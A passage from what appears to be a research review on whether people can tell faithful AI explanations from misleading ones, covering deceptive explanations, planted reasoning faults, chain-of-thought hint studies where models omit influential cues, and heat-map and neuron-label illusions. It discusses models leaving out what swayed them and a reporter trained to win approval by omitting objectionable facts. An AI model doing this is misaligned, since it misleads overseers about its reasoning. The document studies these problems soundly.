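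Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that they would not support the verdict even if everything in them were true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less after an invalid explanation than after a valid one, a difference about as large as the increase in belief from adding an explanation at all. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For true headlines that the system called false, however, invalid logic made no reliable difference.

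Even people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when a deceptive explanation came with them. But they rated their knowledge after judging the headline, so the explanation may have made some of them feel well informed.

### Faults planted in reasoning text

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on which faults people notice. The researchers took 400 moral scenarios from a public collection, each with a picture, a short description and a label of acceptable or unacceptable. An AI model wrote step-by-step reasoning that led to a verdict on each scenario, and the researchers checked that the reasoning was sound. They left some of these texts unchanged. In the rest, they either removed a step that the verdict depended on, added a contradiction, or added a detail that appeared in neither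 the picture nor the description. Half of the verdicts matched the collection's labels.

The researchers then recruited 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person saw only one text, so nobody could learn from earlier examples what kind of fault to expect. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

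An answer of "no error" is a kind of endorsement, so these results give a likelihood ratio for the reasoning itself. The ratio is the share of people who gave that answer for a clean text (84.5%) divided by the share who gave it for a faulty one.

| Reasoning text | Flagged an error | Passed it | Likelihood ratio of passing | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 84.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
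| Step left out | 39.4% | 60.6% | 1.39 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 31.0% | 2.73 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 33.7% | 2.51 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People caught about two thirds of the contradictions and inventions, but fewer than two fifths of the missing steps. If half the texts were clean and half lacked a step, only 58% of the texts that readers accepted would be clean.

People's objections were better evidence of whether a text was flawed than their approval was. They flagged texts with a missing step about 2.5 times as often as clean ones, and texts with a contradiction about 4.5 times as often.

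These ratios do not show whether people can spot an unfaithful account of the model's reasoning. Park and colleagues chose the verdicts and altered the texts themselves, and even the unaltered texts may not describe how any model would have decided.

Readers judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. Only 4% of people reported an error in a clean text when its verdict matched the collection's label, but 27% did when it did not. Some of those 27% may have been right, since reasoning that leads to a wrong moral verdict arguably contains an error. Disagreement also seems to have made people read more critically. The likelihood ratio for contradictions was about 2.1 when the verdict matched the label and 4.1 when it did not. For missing steps it was 1.4 in both cases, so any extra suspicion did not help people tell an incomplete text from a complete one. Each of these rates is based on only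 about 100 readers.

Agreement and trust moved together, with a correlation of 0.82. Both fell as people flagged more errors, but these correlations were weaker (−0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust). Contradictions and inventions each lowered trust by about a point, and a missing step lowered it by about 0.4, so Park and colleagues go too far in concluding that people often equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws in the model's reasoning". But the verdict mattered more than any flaw, with average agreement after a clean text at 5.86 when the verdict matched the label and 2.54 when it did not.

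People who missed a planted error rated the text almost as highly as others rated text with no planted error, averaging 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust. Those who flagged an error averaged 3.30 and 1.99. Noticing the error may not have caused the lower ratings, since people who disliked the verdict may have gone looking for an error.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of people who missed the error and also gave a high rating for agreement or trust. For missing steps, the main text gives 27.5%, but the appendix gives 42% when the verdict matched the label and 35% when it did not, and no average of those two can be 27.5%. In both sets of figures, the rate for missing steps is roughly twice the rate for the other faults or higher.

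### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of each text, adding words such as "might" and "possibly" to some and "definitely" and "without doubt" to others. People flagged an error in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Agreement and reported trust hardly changed, so a developer who relied on trust ratings would not have noticed that confident wording made people less likely to object.

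The researchers describe this as a loss of ability to detect errors, which is only partly justified. The rate averages about 46% across the three tones but 58% across the three kinds of fault, so the figures for tone must include texts without faults. Some of the drop could therefore be people raising fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But Park and colleagues report that the drop was largest for missing steps, the fault people were already worst at finding, so confident wording probably did hide some real faults.

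### Why missing steps are hard to see

Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but they can notice a missing step only if they know what should have been there. Park and colleagues suggest that people also fill in gaps themselves, because in ordinary conversation we leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. They concede that some of the omissions in their study may have been harmless for this reason, in which case the 39.4% detection rate understates how often people catch a gap that matters.

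Omission is the fault most relevant to the proposal that a translation of an AI's knowledge is correct if people endorse it. In the vault example, suppose the predictor's computation accounts for a fake picture in front of the camera, but the reporter answers only that the camera will show the diamond on its pedestal. The answer is true, and nothing in it suggests that anything is missing. The owners would endorse it, just as the legal experts trusted the bail program when the summary left out race.

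The owners would also be in a worse position than the people in this experiment, who could compare the reasoning with the picture and the description. Park and colleagues also asked these people directly whether there was an error, which probably made them more careful than usual. If developers trained the reporter to win approval, the training would reward it for leaving out whatever made people object.

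Telling readers what to look for might help them find faults. Park and colleagues also used AI models to check the texts. When they asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, as they had asked people, the checker caught 31% of missing steps and wrongly flagged 20% of clean texts. When they defined the three kinds of fault, it caught 79% of missing steps with no increase in false alarms. A further instruction to look for missing premises raised this to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50% and the checker caught fewer of the other faults. Nobody has repeated this comparison with the human readers. The person who writes the instructions must also already suspect an omission.

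### When people ignore the explanation

Not every experiment finds that bad explanations persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues played people 20-second clips of past Eurovision Song Contest entries and gave them the lyrics. Each person guessed whether each of ten songs had come first or last, then saw the predictions of a supposed AI system, which were right half the time, and could change their answers. One group of 40 saw only the predictions. Another 40 also saw "bogus" explanations, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics and which were unrelated to how the researchers had produced the predictions.

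Seven people with bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten people without them. The difference is not statistically significant and could reflect existing differences between the groups. Before anyone saw the AI's predictions, the group that would get explanations took longer to answer and got more answers right (70% against 63%). Across both groups, people switched on average in only 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them.

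Most participants who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. Nobody remarked that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although the researchers had told participants that the AI worked only from the artist, country and lyrics. People who saw explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, but only 31 people completed that questionnaire. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) tested an unreliable system on a task that people find hard to assess. Its 162 participants also reported more trust when they saw potentially misleading explanations than when they saw the predictions alone.

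Spillner and colleagues suspect that people grew attached to their answers because they had chosen before seeing the AI's. That can't be the whole reason, because participants in the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues also gave their own rating first. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, by Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), 50 people also chose first, picking a route on a map marked only with travel times. An AI system then recommended a route that was typically longer and gave an explanation with almost no useful content, and 44 people changed their route at least once.

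People changed route 15% of the time with the least persuasive style of explanation and over 43% of the time with the two most persuasive styles. When a system gave an equally bad recommendation without an explicit explanation, they changed route 10.7% of the time. That system also ranked the routes by speed in a table, so the lower rate reflects the clearer layout as well as the missing explanation.

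The more likely difference between the two studies is the information people had. Spillner's participants had heard the songs, and the AI supposedly had not. In a pilot with ten people, those who could watch the performances guessed correctly 84% of the time, compared with 66% for those who had only the lyrics and basic details. Participants could reasonably overrule a system that lacked the music, and five people commented that the AI had too little information. The route-choosers knew only the roads' travel times, and probably cared little which way they went.

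Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, give more direct evidence that prior knowledge matters. They showed 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right, and the other 30 were wrong and came with explanations meant to keep people's trust. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

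When people gave the explanation as their reason, wrong answers scored 4.53 on average and right answers 4.59. When they cited their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Fan and colleagues take the small gap in the first case to mean that people who rely on explanations can't tell when the answer is wrong. The gap may be small partly because people who recognise a wrong answer are likely to cite their own knowledge instead of the explanation.

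The results by difficulty don't depend on the reasons people gave. On easy questions, people gave wrong answers an average trust rating of 3.69 and right answers 4.98, so they could tell them apart despite the persuasive explanations. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points. In mathematics and logic, wrong answers were rated about a point lower than right ones, but in biology and medicine they were rated higher, at 5.10 against 4.76.

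## Tests of whether readers understand how the model reached its answer

Missing a planted error in a text doesn't show whether a reader misunderstood the model. To test readers' understanding, researchers first have to establish what influenced the model's output, as the lender's engineer did when she changed the postcode.

### What reasoning text leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added cues to the questions they gave language models, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young's (2026) summary in *Lie to Me*, the cues swayed the models' answers, but the reasoning text never mentioned them.

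In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to write long reasoning texts. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The texts that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so readers can't assume that a long text is complete.

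Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 don't apply to every model that writes reasoning text. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Young cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

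These rates also depend on the classification method. When Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a person who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

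Hint experiments are a special case because researchers insert something that shouldn't matter and count mentions of it. In ordinary reasoning text, many sentences might have influenced the answer, and a reader has to work out which ones did.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They argue that readers who get this wrong will also be wrong about how the model got from the question to its answer.

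They first had to find out which sentences had an influence. They took 15 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve them. They then chose a target sentence in the reasoning text and tested the earlier sentences one by one:

1. They deleted one earlier sentence and left everything else in place, including the original question.
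2. They had the model write the target sentence again.
3. They had another language model rate how close the new sentence was in meaning to the original.
4. If the rating was 2 or lower out of 10, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the target. If it was 8 or higher, they counted it as having no influence. They discarded the cases in between.

The models always chose the most probable next word, so random variation could not explain a change. The researchers checked 200 of the similarity ratings by hand and agreed with all of them. They never deleted the sentence immediately before the target, because the model would then write that sentence again.

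One of the resulting questions concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and asks how far he runs in a week. Participants saw the reasoning text up to the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." They had to pick which of four earlier sentences would have changed the target if the researchers had deleted it:

- A remarks that James is doing sprints.
- B restates the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres.
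- C is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D is "First, let's understand the components here."

They also saw how the replacement sentence began: "So first, maybe I should find ..."

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the natural choice because it contains the 60 metres. The model could still get the distance without B from the question, which the researchers had left in place. Without C, the model began to plan the calculation instead of listing another fact.

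### How well readers did

Levy and colleagues gave the same 50 questions to 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and paid bonuses to the higher scorers. The average score was 29.0%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%.

Participants with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and those with master's degrees did no better than those with bachelor's degrees. Frequent use of AI tools and familiarity with reasoning text made no detectable difference either. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and those who took longer were not more accurate. All of them had a degree and presumably few had studied language models professionally, so the experiment doesn't show how much real expertise would help.

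Each question had one sentence that influenced the target and three that did not. Dividing the rate at which people chose the influential sentence by the average rate at which they chose each of the others gives something close to a likelihood ratio for faithfulness.

| Reasoning text written by | Chose the influential sentence | Chose each other sentence, on average | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
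| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% | 20.7% | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.9% | 26.4% | 0.79 |
| Both | 29.0% | 23.7% | 1.23 |

For Qwen's texts the ratio is below 1, so the sentences readers picked were slightly less likely to have mattered than sentences chosen at random. For DeepSeek's texts, readers' choices were somewhat informative, though slightly less so than acceptance of a verdict in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. The comparison is rough because participants here had to choose one of four sentences and could not reject them all.

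### When most readers agree

Levy and colleagues tested whether the most popular answer was more reliable than any one person's, as it can be when readers make different mistakes. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, far more agreement than guessing would produce. The popular answer was right on 40% of those questions.

The paper's abstract gives this figure as 42%, but the introduction and results give 40%. The 40% figure is probably correct, because it equals ten right answers out of 25 questions, and no whole number of right answers equals 42%.

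Ten out of 25 is more than the six or so expected from guessing, but guessing would produce ten or more about 7% of the time. Agreement may therefore carry a little information. The most popular answer was still wrong more often than not, and Levy and colleagues report that it became less accurate as agreement rose. The readers' mistakes were not independent, presumably because they all looked for the sentence that would have supported the target in a text written by a person. Averaging over more readers removes individual mistakes but not shared ones.

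Asking many people whether a translation of an AI's knowledge is right may not settle the question, because a strong consensus would show that they read the translation in the same way. Levy and colleagues' readers also agreed in their reading.

### Whether a deletion finds what a reader means by a reason

The deletion test uses its own definition of influence, which is odd for some questions, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that readers misunderstood how the models solved the problems.

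In one problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. In the target sentence, the model multiplies 4 by 20 to get the size of Charleston's flock. Most people chose the earlier sentence containing "four times", but the correct answer was the one saying that Seattle has 20 sheep. A person asked for the reasons behind the calculation would name both. The "four times" sentence was not the correct answer because the model had repeated that fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed nothing.

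Any test that deletes one item at a time can miss the influence of information that appears more than once. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one leaves the other, so neither appears to have had an influence. Reasoning text repeats itself a lot, and the model could always still see the question, which also contained the facts. The test is therefore more likely to pick out sentences that steer what the model does next, such as "let me break this down", than sentences that carry information.

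In another problem, a shopper buys 16 glasses and every second one is cheaper. The model has just arrived at $64 when it writes the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?" Most people chose a sentence about the discounted price. The correct answer was the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted it, the model stated the total instead of checking its work.

Language models may use text very differently from people. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning text is best understood as a store of the intermediate results a model needs to continue its computation. On this view, the meaning people find in a sentence may be incidental to its function in that computation.

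The effect could also come from a near-tie. A model that always takes the most probable next word can switch to a different sentence after a tiny change if two continuations were almost equally probable. In that case the deletion caused the switch, but almost any other change might have done the same. Repeating each deletion with some randomness in the model's choices, and counting how often the target changed, would help separate near-ties from real dependence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by estimating how much each part of a reasoning text changes the probability of what follows.

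The test also covers only the next sentence. Whether the model lists a fact or plans a calculation in that sentence, it will probably still find that James runs 540 metres a week. Both models solved all the problems that Levy and colleagues used. A reader may therefore have a good enough explanation of why the model answered 540 (it multiplied three by three by 60) and still fail to predict the wording of each step.

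These objections weaken the claim that people construct a false story about how the model solved the problem. They have less force against the finding that people can't tell from a reasoning text which of its sentences influenced the model, because participants were asked exactly that question, phrased in terms of deleting sentences, and the hint showed them what would change.

School math problems are also a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Levy and colleagues chose them so that participants could concentrate on the links between sentences, and they expect the same pattern in other domains. The 17-point gap between the two models suggests that results may vary a lot between models. Wei and colleagues also found that the structure of reasoning differed notably across models and across domains.

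*ReasoningFlow* (2026) provides some support, using harder problems from the AIME mathematics competition and another open model, QwQ-32B. It compares the relations between steps that are visible in the text with the influence of earlier steps on later ones, measured by blocking the model's attention to an earlier step. The two did not match, and the limited correlation between them came mainly from distance, since steps close together tend to be related on either measure. No human readers took part, so this is only indirect evidence about what people would conclude.

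### Predicting what the model will do

Predicting the model's output is a more practical test of understanding. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, the prediction test that Jacovi and Goldberg allowed, from counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts what the model will do with an altered input. The questions about deleted sentences resemble counterfactual simulation, except that participants knew the output and had to work out which alteration had produced it.

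Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both versions with 32 undergraduates who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers tested five kinds of explanation. In the forward version, students studied 16 examples of a model's behaviour and predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same cases again. The researchers made sure the model was wrong as often as it was right, so students could not do well by simply giving the correct answer.

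Before they saw explanations, students predicted the model's output correctly 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for the income data. Most explanations produced no clear improvement. LIME, a method that estimates how much each fact about a person influenced the output, raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy by about 9.5 points when students predicted how the model would respond to an altered input. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, so they would expect about one "significant" result by chance. Because their estimates were uncertain by about ten points in either direction, the other explanations may have helped by amounts too small to detect.

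Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them "why the system thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether they then got the counterfactual question right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the interval for the income data was almost the same. These intervals are wide enough to include a useful but modest link between ratings and understanding. The researchers tested for a link only in the counterfactual version of the test.

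Readers can rate an explanation method highly even when it helps them little. On the income data, students gave the method that combined several explanations an average rating of 5.10, second only to LIME's 5.36, but it raised their accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 11 points for LIME.

### Explanations with a known degree of error

Hase and Bansal didn't know how faithful their explanations were, so when an explanation didn't help, it might have been unfaithful, or faithful but hard to use. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing both the AI and its explanations.

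In one study, 200 participants saw a wavy line on a graph and predicted whether the AI would label it Class A or Class B. The researchers had inserted a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B, surrounded by random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map on the graph marked the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used. For some participants, it covered exactly the correct stretch. For others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the correct stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it.

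| Overlap of the heat map with the true region | Correct predictions | Participants who named the rule | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | not stated |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Participants with the 70% and 55% heat maps scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing and, in the researchers' planned tests, clearly worse than those with fully correct heat maps. The difference between the 85% and 100% groups was inconclusive. Small errors in an explanation may be harmless, but the experiment doesn't show where they start to matter. Every group saw a heat map, so badly misplaced ones may have misled people or may just have given them nothing to use.

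Even with a perfectly faithful heat map (100% overlap), only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, and many others stayed near chance. The heat map showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that peaks and valleys decided the class. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 could name the rule, nine gave a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of those nine may have found it hard to put a visual pattern into words, but if not, people can learn to predict a system while believing something false about how it works.

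Because Baer and colleagues controlled how faithful the explanations were, their last column comes close to the data needed to calculate the likelihood ratio for faithfulness. People were about 1.6 times as likely to say they understood the AI when the heat map was fully correct as when it was 55% correct, so saying this is only weak evidence that a heat map is faithful. It is also an imperfect measure of endorsement, since participants rated their own understanding rather than the heat map's correctness.

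People's ratings of the explanations correlated with how accurately they predicted only when the explanations were fully correct (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43). With less correct heat maps, the correlations were mostly near zero. This is unsurprising for heat maps that were 70% or 55% correct, because almost everyone predicted at near chance and accuracy varied little. But at 85%, most correlations were already close to zero even though some people still predicted well. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but if the result holds up, a person's sense of having understood is useful evidence only when the explanation is faithful, and we are usually trying to find out whether it is.

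The invented AI was always right by design, so a heat map that matched the AI's reasoning also matched the correct reasoning for the task. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a faithful explanation reveals a bad rule. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the two kinds of match separately in future work.

### Readable texts and the people who rate them

Language models' reasoning texts are often long and repetitive, so developers might reasonably rewrite them for readers. People do prefer the rewritten versions. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed 100 people questions about a passage of facts, each with an answer and one of four kinds of reasoning, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. There were 25 people for each kind:

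- R1's original reasoning text averaged about 3.4, the lowest on every measure. It was also the most tiring to read.
- Another model's summaries of that text mostly scored around 4.5.
- Post-hoc explanations, also by the other model, scored about 4.3.
- Step-by-step solutions that a rule-based program had assembled from the relevant facts scored between 4.6 and 4.9.

The researchers also trained smaller models on the four kinds of text. R1's original text produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, while the program's tidy solutions produced some of the least accurate. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), a longer version of the work, reports that correct reasoning led to a correct answer on only 28% of test problems.

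The experiment did not test whether the raters understood the model. The questionnaire had an item on "faithfulness", but that item was about whether the reasoning fitted the facts in the passage. The results also don't show that people dislike the reasoning that models really use, because a text can be good training material without being a faithful account of why a particular model answered as it did.

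Participants rated the program's solutions 4.86 out of 5 for helping them see why the model had reached its conclusion, even though the program had built those solutions from the facts in the passage, without reference to any model's reasoning. As in Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted a clear argument for the answer as an account of how the model had found it.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared people's preferences with their ability to find errors. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats, and planted a single error in some of the texts. Fifty people looked for errors and said which format they preferred overall.

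| Format | Preferred by | Saw an error in a clean text | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

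The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding errors. The researchers stress the false alarms, but those figures rest on few judgments. Each person judged each format once in this part of the study, so there were at most 50 judgments per format, and two and five false alarms in 26 texts would give the reported 7.7% and 19.2%. The gap in finding the planted error is much wider and harder to attribute to chance. Preference was still somewhat informative, since plain step-by-step text and the series of smaller problems were both popular and the best for finding errors. The tests also differed slightly between formats, because the researchers planted errors in factual problems for only two of them.

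Lim and colleagues also asked readers which step led most directly to the answer. They measured agreement among readers because they thought the correct choice was too hard to define. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was lowest for the template format, although 64% of responses to that format identified a point where the reasoning changed course, more than for any other format. A visible structure may help people see that a text has parts without helping them see which part matters.

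High agreement would not have shown that readers were right either, because the popular answer was often wrong in the deletion test. But when agreement about a text's key step is low, most readers can't be right about that step, however clear they found the text.

### Reading too much into a true explanation

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people may form false beliefs about a model even when its explanation is faithful and they understand it. They used models simple enough for the explanations to be exactly true, and showed 200 people four kinds of explanation. For each one, participants judged one statement about something the explanation specified and another about something it left open.

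In the lender's case, a faithful explanation might be that the model would have approved the woman if she had lived in a different postcode. This doesn't show how much postcode matters in the model's decisions overall, though a reader could easily take it to mean that postcode is the most important factor. A change in income or age might matter more for most applicants.

People were better at recognising what information an explanation gave than what it left out. They most often read too much into the explanations that were easiest to understand, such as a chart of how important each factor was. Those who made this mistake were more confident than those who noticed that the information was missing.

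## Ratings of accounts of a model's internals

The models in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues were simple enough for their explanations to be exactly true. Explanations of large neural networks are not guaranteed to be true, because nobody assigned meanings to the networks' activations, the intermediate numbers that units called neurons produce on the way to an answer. An account of a model's internals is an attempt to say what its activations represent or do. Such accounts are the closest thing researchers now have to the translation of an AI's knowledge that Christiano and colleagues wanted.

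There are three main kinds of account of a model's internals, and a person can look at and approve of each. Researchers can compute a heat map from the network's internal calculations. They can label a neuron, or a feature (a pattern across many neurons), with a phrase such as "dogs". More recently, they have trained language models to turn a set of activations into a passage of English.

### Heat maps of scrambled networks

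A heat map for a photograph of a bird looks right if it traces the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether such maps depend on the network at all. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when someone erases that learning.

They destroyed it in two ways. In one test, they replaced the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network to memorise them. That network did no better than guessing on new images, so it had learned no real link between image and label for a map to show.

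Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same map however much of the network the researchers had scrambled. Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, did change, and so did GradCAM's. With integrated gradients, another widely used method, the values changed because scrambling made it arbitrary whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, but the bird was still recognisable. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the bird's visibility to the method's multiplication by the image itself, which preserves the image's shapes.

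They also ran an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in an image without using a neural network. Its output looked very similar to the maps that had failed the test.

They did not ask people to rate the maps, but the ratings are easy to predict for the methods that failed. If the maps of a trained network and a scrambled one look the same, people will endorse both equally often, so the likelihood ratio will be 1 for every rater, however expert.

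*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later reported that the test's results depend on the task. Guided BackProp passed when the researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to scrambling the weights, though the outcome also depended on how the researchers chose the random weights. Neither paper disputes that a map should depend on the network it explains. But a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels, so passing the test doesn't show that the map is accurate.

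### Maps drawn by people

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared computed maps with maps that people had drawn. They asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and explain their answers, either in words or by highlighting text. They also had BERT, a language model from Google, answer the questions, and computed maps of its answers with integrated gradients and one other method. The computed maps were scattered over the whole passage, so the researchers kept only the 15 highest-scoring words to make the maps look more like human ones.

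Another 136 people then judged whether answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI. The human maps scored 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale of helpfulness than those from integrated gradients.

People drew their maps by highlighting the words behind their own answers, so these maps could describe BERT's computation only by coincidence. Measured on the words that people had highlighted, the two kinds of map overlapped by less than 25%.

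Participants rated how much the explanation helped them assess the answer, and a map that highlighted only the answer scored about as well as the human maps. They seem to have liked whatever led them quickly to the right part of the passage, so the ratings don't show that they took the human maps for a truer account of BERT. Still, a developer who chose between maps by their helpfulness ratings would have picked the ones that had nothing to do with the model.

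Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to judge the AI's answers less accurately (a correlation of −0.26), and so did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38). The study's design explains some of this, because half the answers were wrong and participants who trusted the AI more were likely to accept more of them. Participants who saw maps from integrated gradients judged 81% of answers correctly, compared with 79% for those with no map and 72% for those with human maps, but these differences were not statistically significant.

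Pafla and colleagues suspect that people compare a map with the words they would have highlighted themselves, which they call "explanation confirmation bias". They noticed this bias in themselves while preparing the study, when they were disappointed by maps that skipped the words they expected. Consistent with this, people rated human maps as higher in quality than integrated gradients when the answer was correct, but not when it was wrong. People who rate maps this way will favour a map of what a person would have found important, which is the equivalent of the human simulator.

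### One neuron, three meanings

Researchers usually describe a neuron by running many inputs through the network, collecting those that activate the neuron most, and looking for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* with more than 600,000 sentences from four collections.

The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", so a reader would have called it a neuron for song titles. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most were about dated events, including a football club's stadium talks in 2006 and an air battle in 1940. In novels, the top sentences were about characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each description fitted its own examples well, although the network was the same each time.

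To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set had been chosen by activation or at random.

| How the ten sentences were selected | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons, so there is no reason to expect it to mean anything. People found patterns in the sentence sets for random directions as often as in those for real neurons. A pattern was therefore good evidence that activation had selected the sentences (the ratio is 80 to 14, or nearly 6) but no evidence that the neuron was special.

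The patterns the annotators saw were real. BERT places similar sentences close together in its activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. Each collection also covers a different region of that space, so the topic changes with the collection. The error is to infer from "these ten sentences are about songs" that "this neuron represents songs", and a reader can't detect it from the ten sentences alone.

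### A description that fits every top example

Many studies have evaluated descriptions by showing raters the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking how well the description matches them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which puts 19 evaluation methods into one mathematical framework, explains that this is not enough because it measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that the description covers. It does not measure how many inputs fit the description but leave the neuron inactive.

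Suppose a neuron in an image network responds to lawns, and researchers study it with 1,000 invented photographs from a pet website. The ten photographs that activate it most all happen to show dogs on grass. A language model proposes the description "dogs", and raters confirm that it fits all ten. The full collection shows something else. (To keep the arithmetic simple, the neuron here is either active or inactive.)

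| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph shows a dog | 15 | 85 |
| Photograph shows no dog | 35 | 865 |

The neuron ignores 85 of the 100 dogs and responds to 35 photographs without one. The correlation between "shows a dog" and "neuron active" is

(15 × 865 − 85 × 35) ÷ √(100 × 900 × 50 × 950) ≈ 0.15

where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The description "lawns" would score 1. But on the top ten examples both descriptions get full marks, so the raters' approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the right description and the wrong one. Better raters wouldn't help, because every photograph they saw really does contain a dog.

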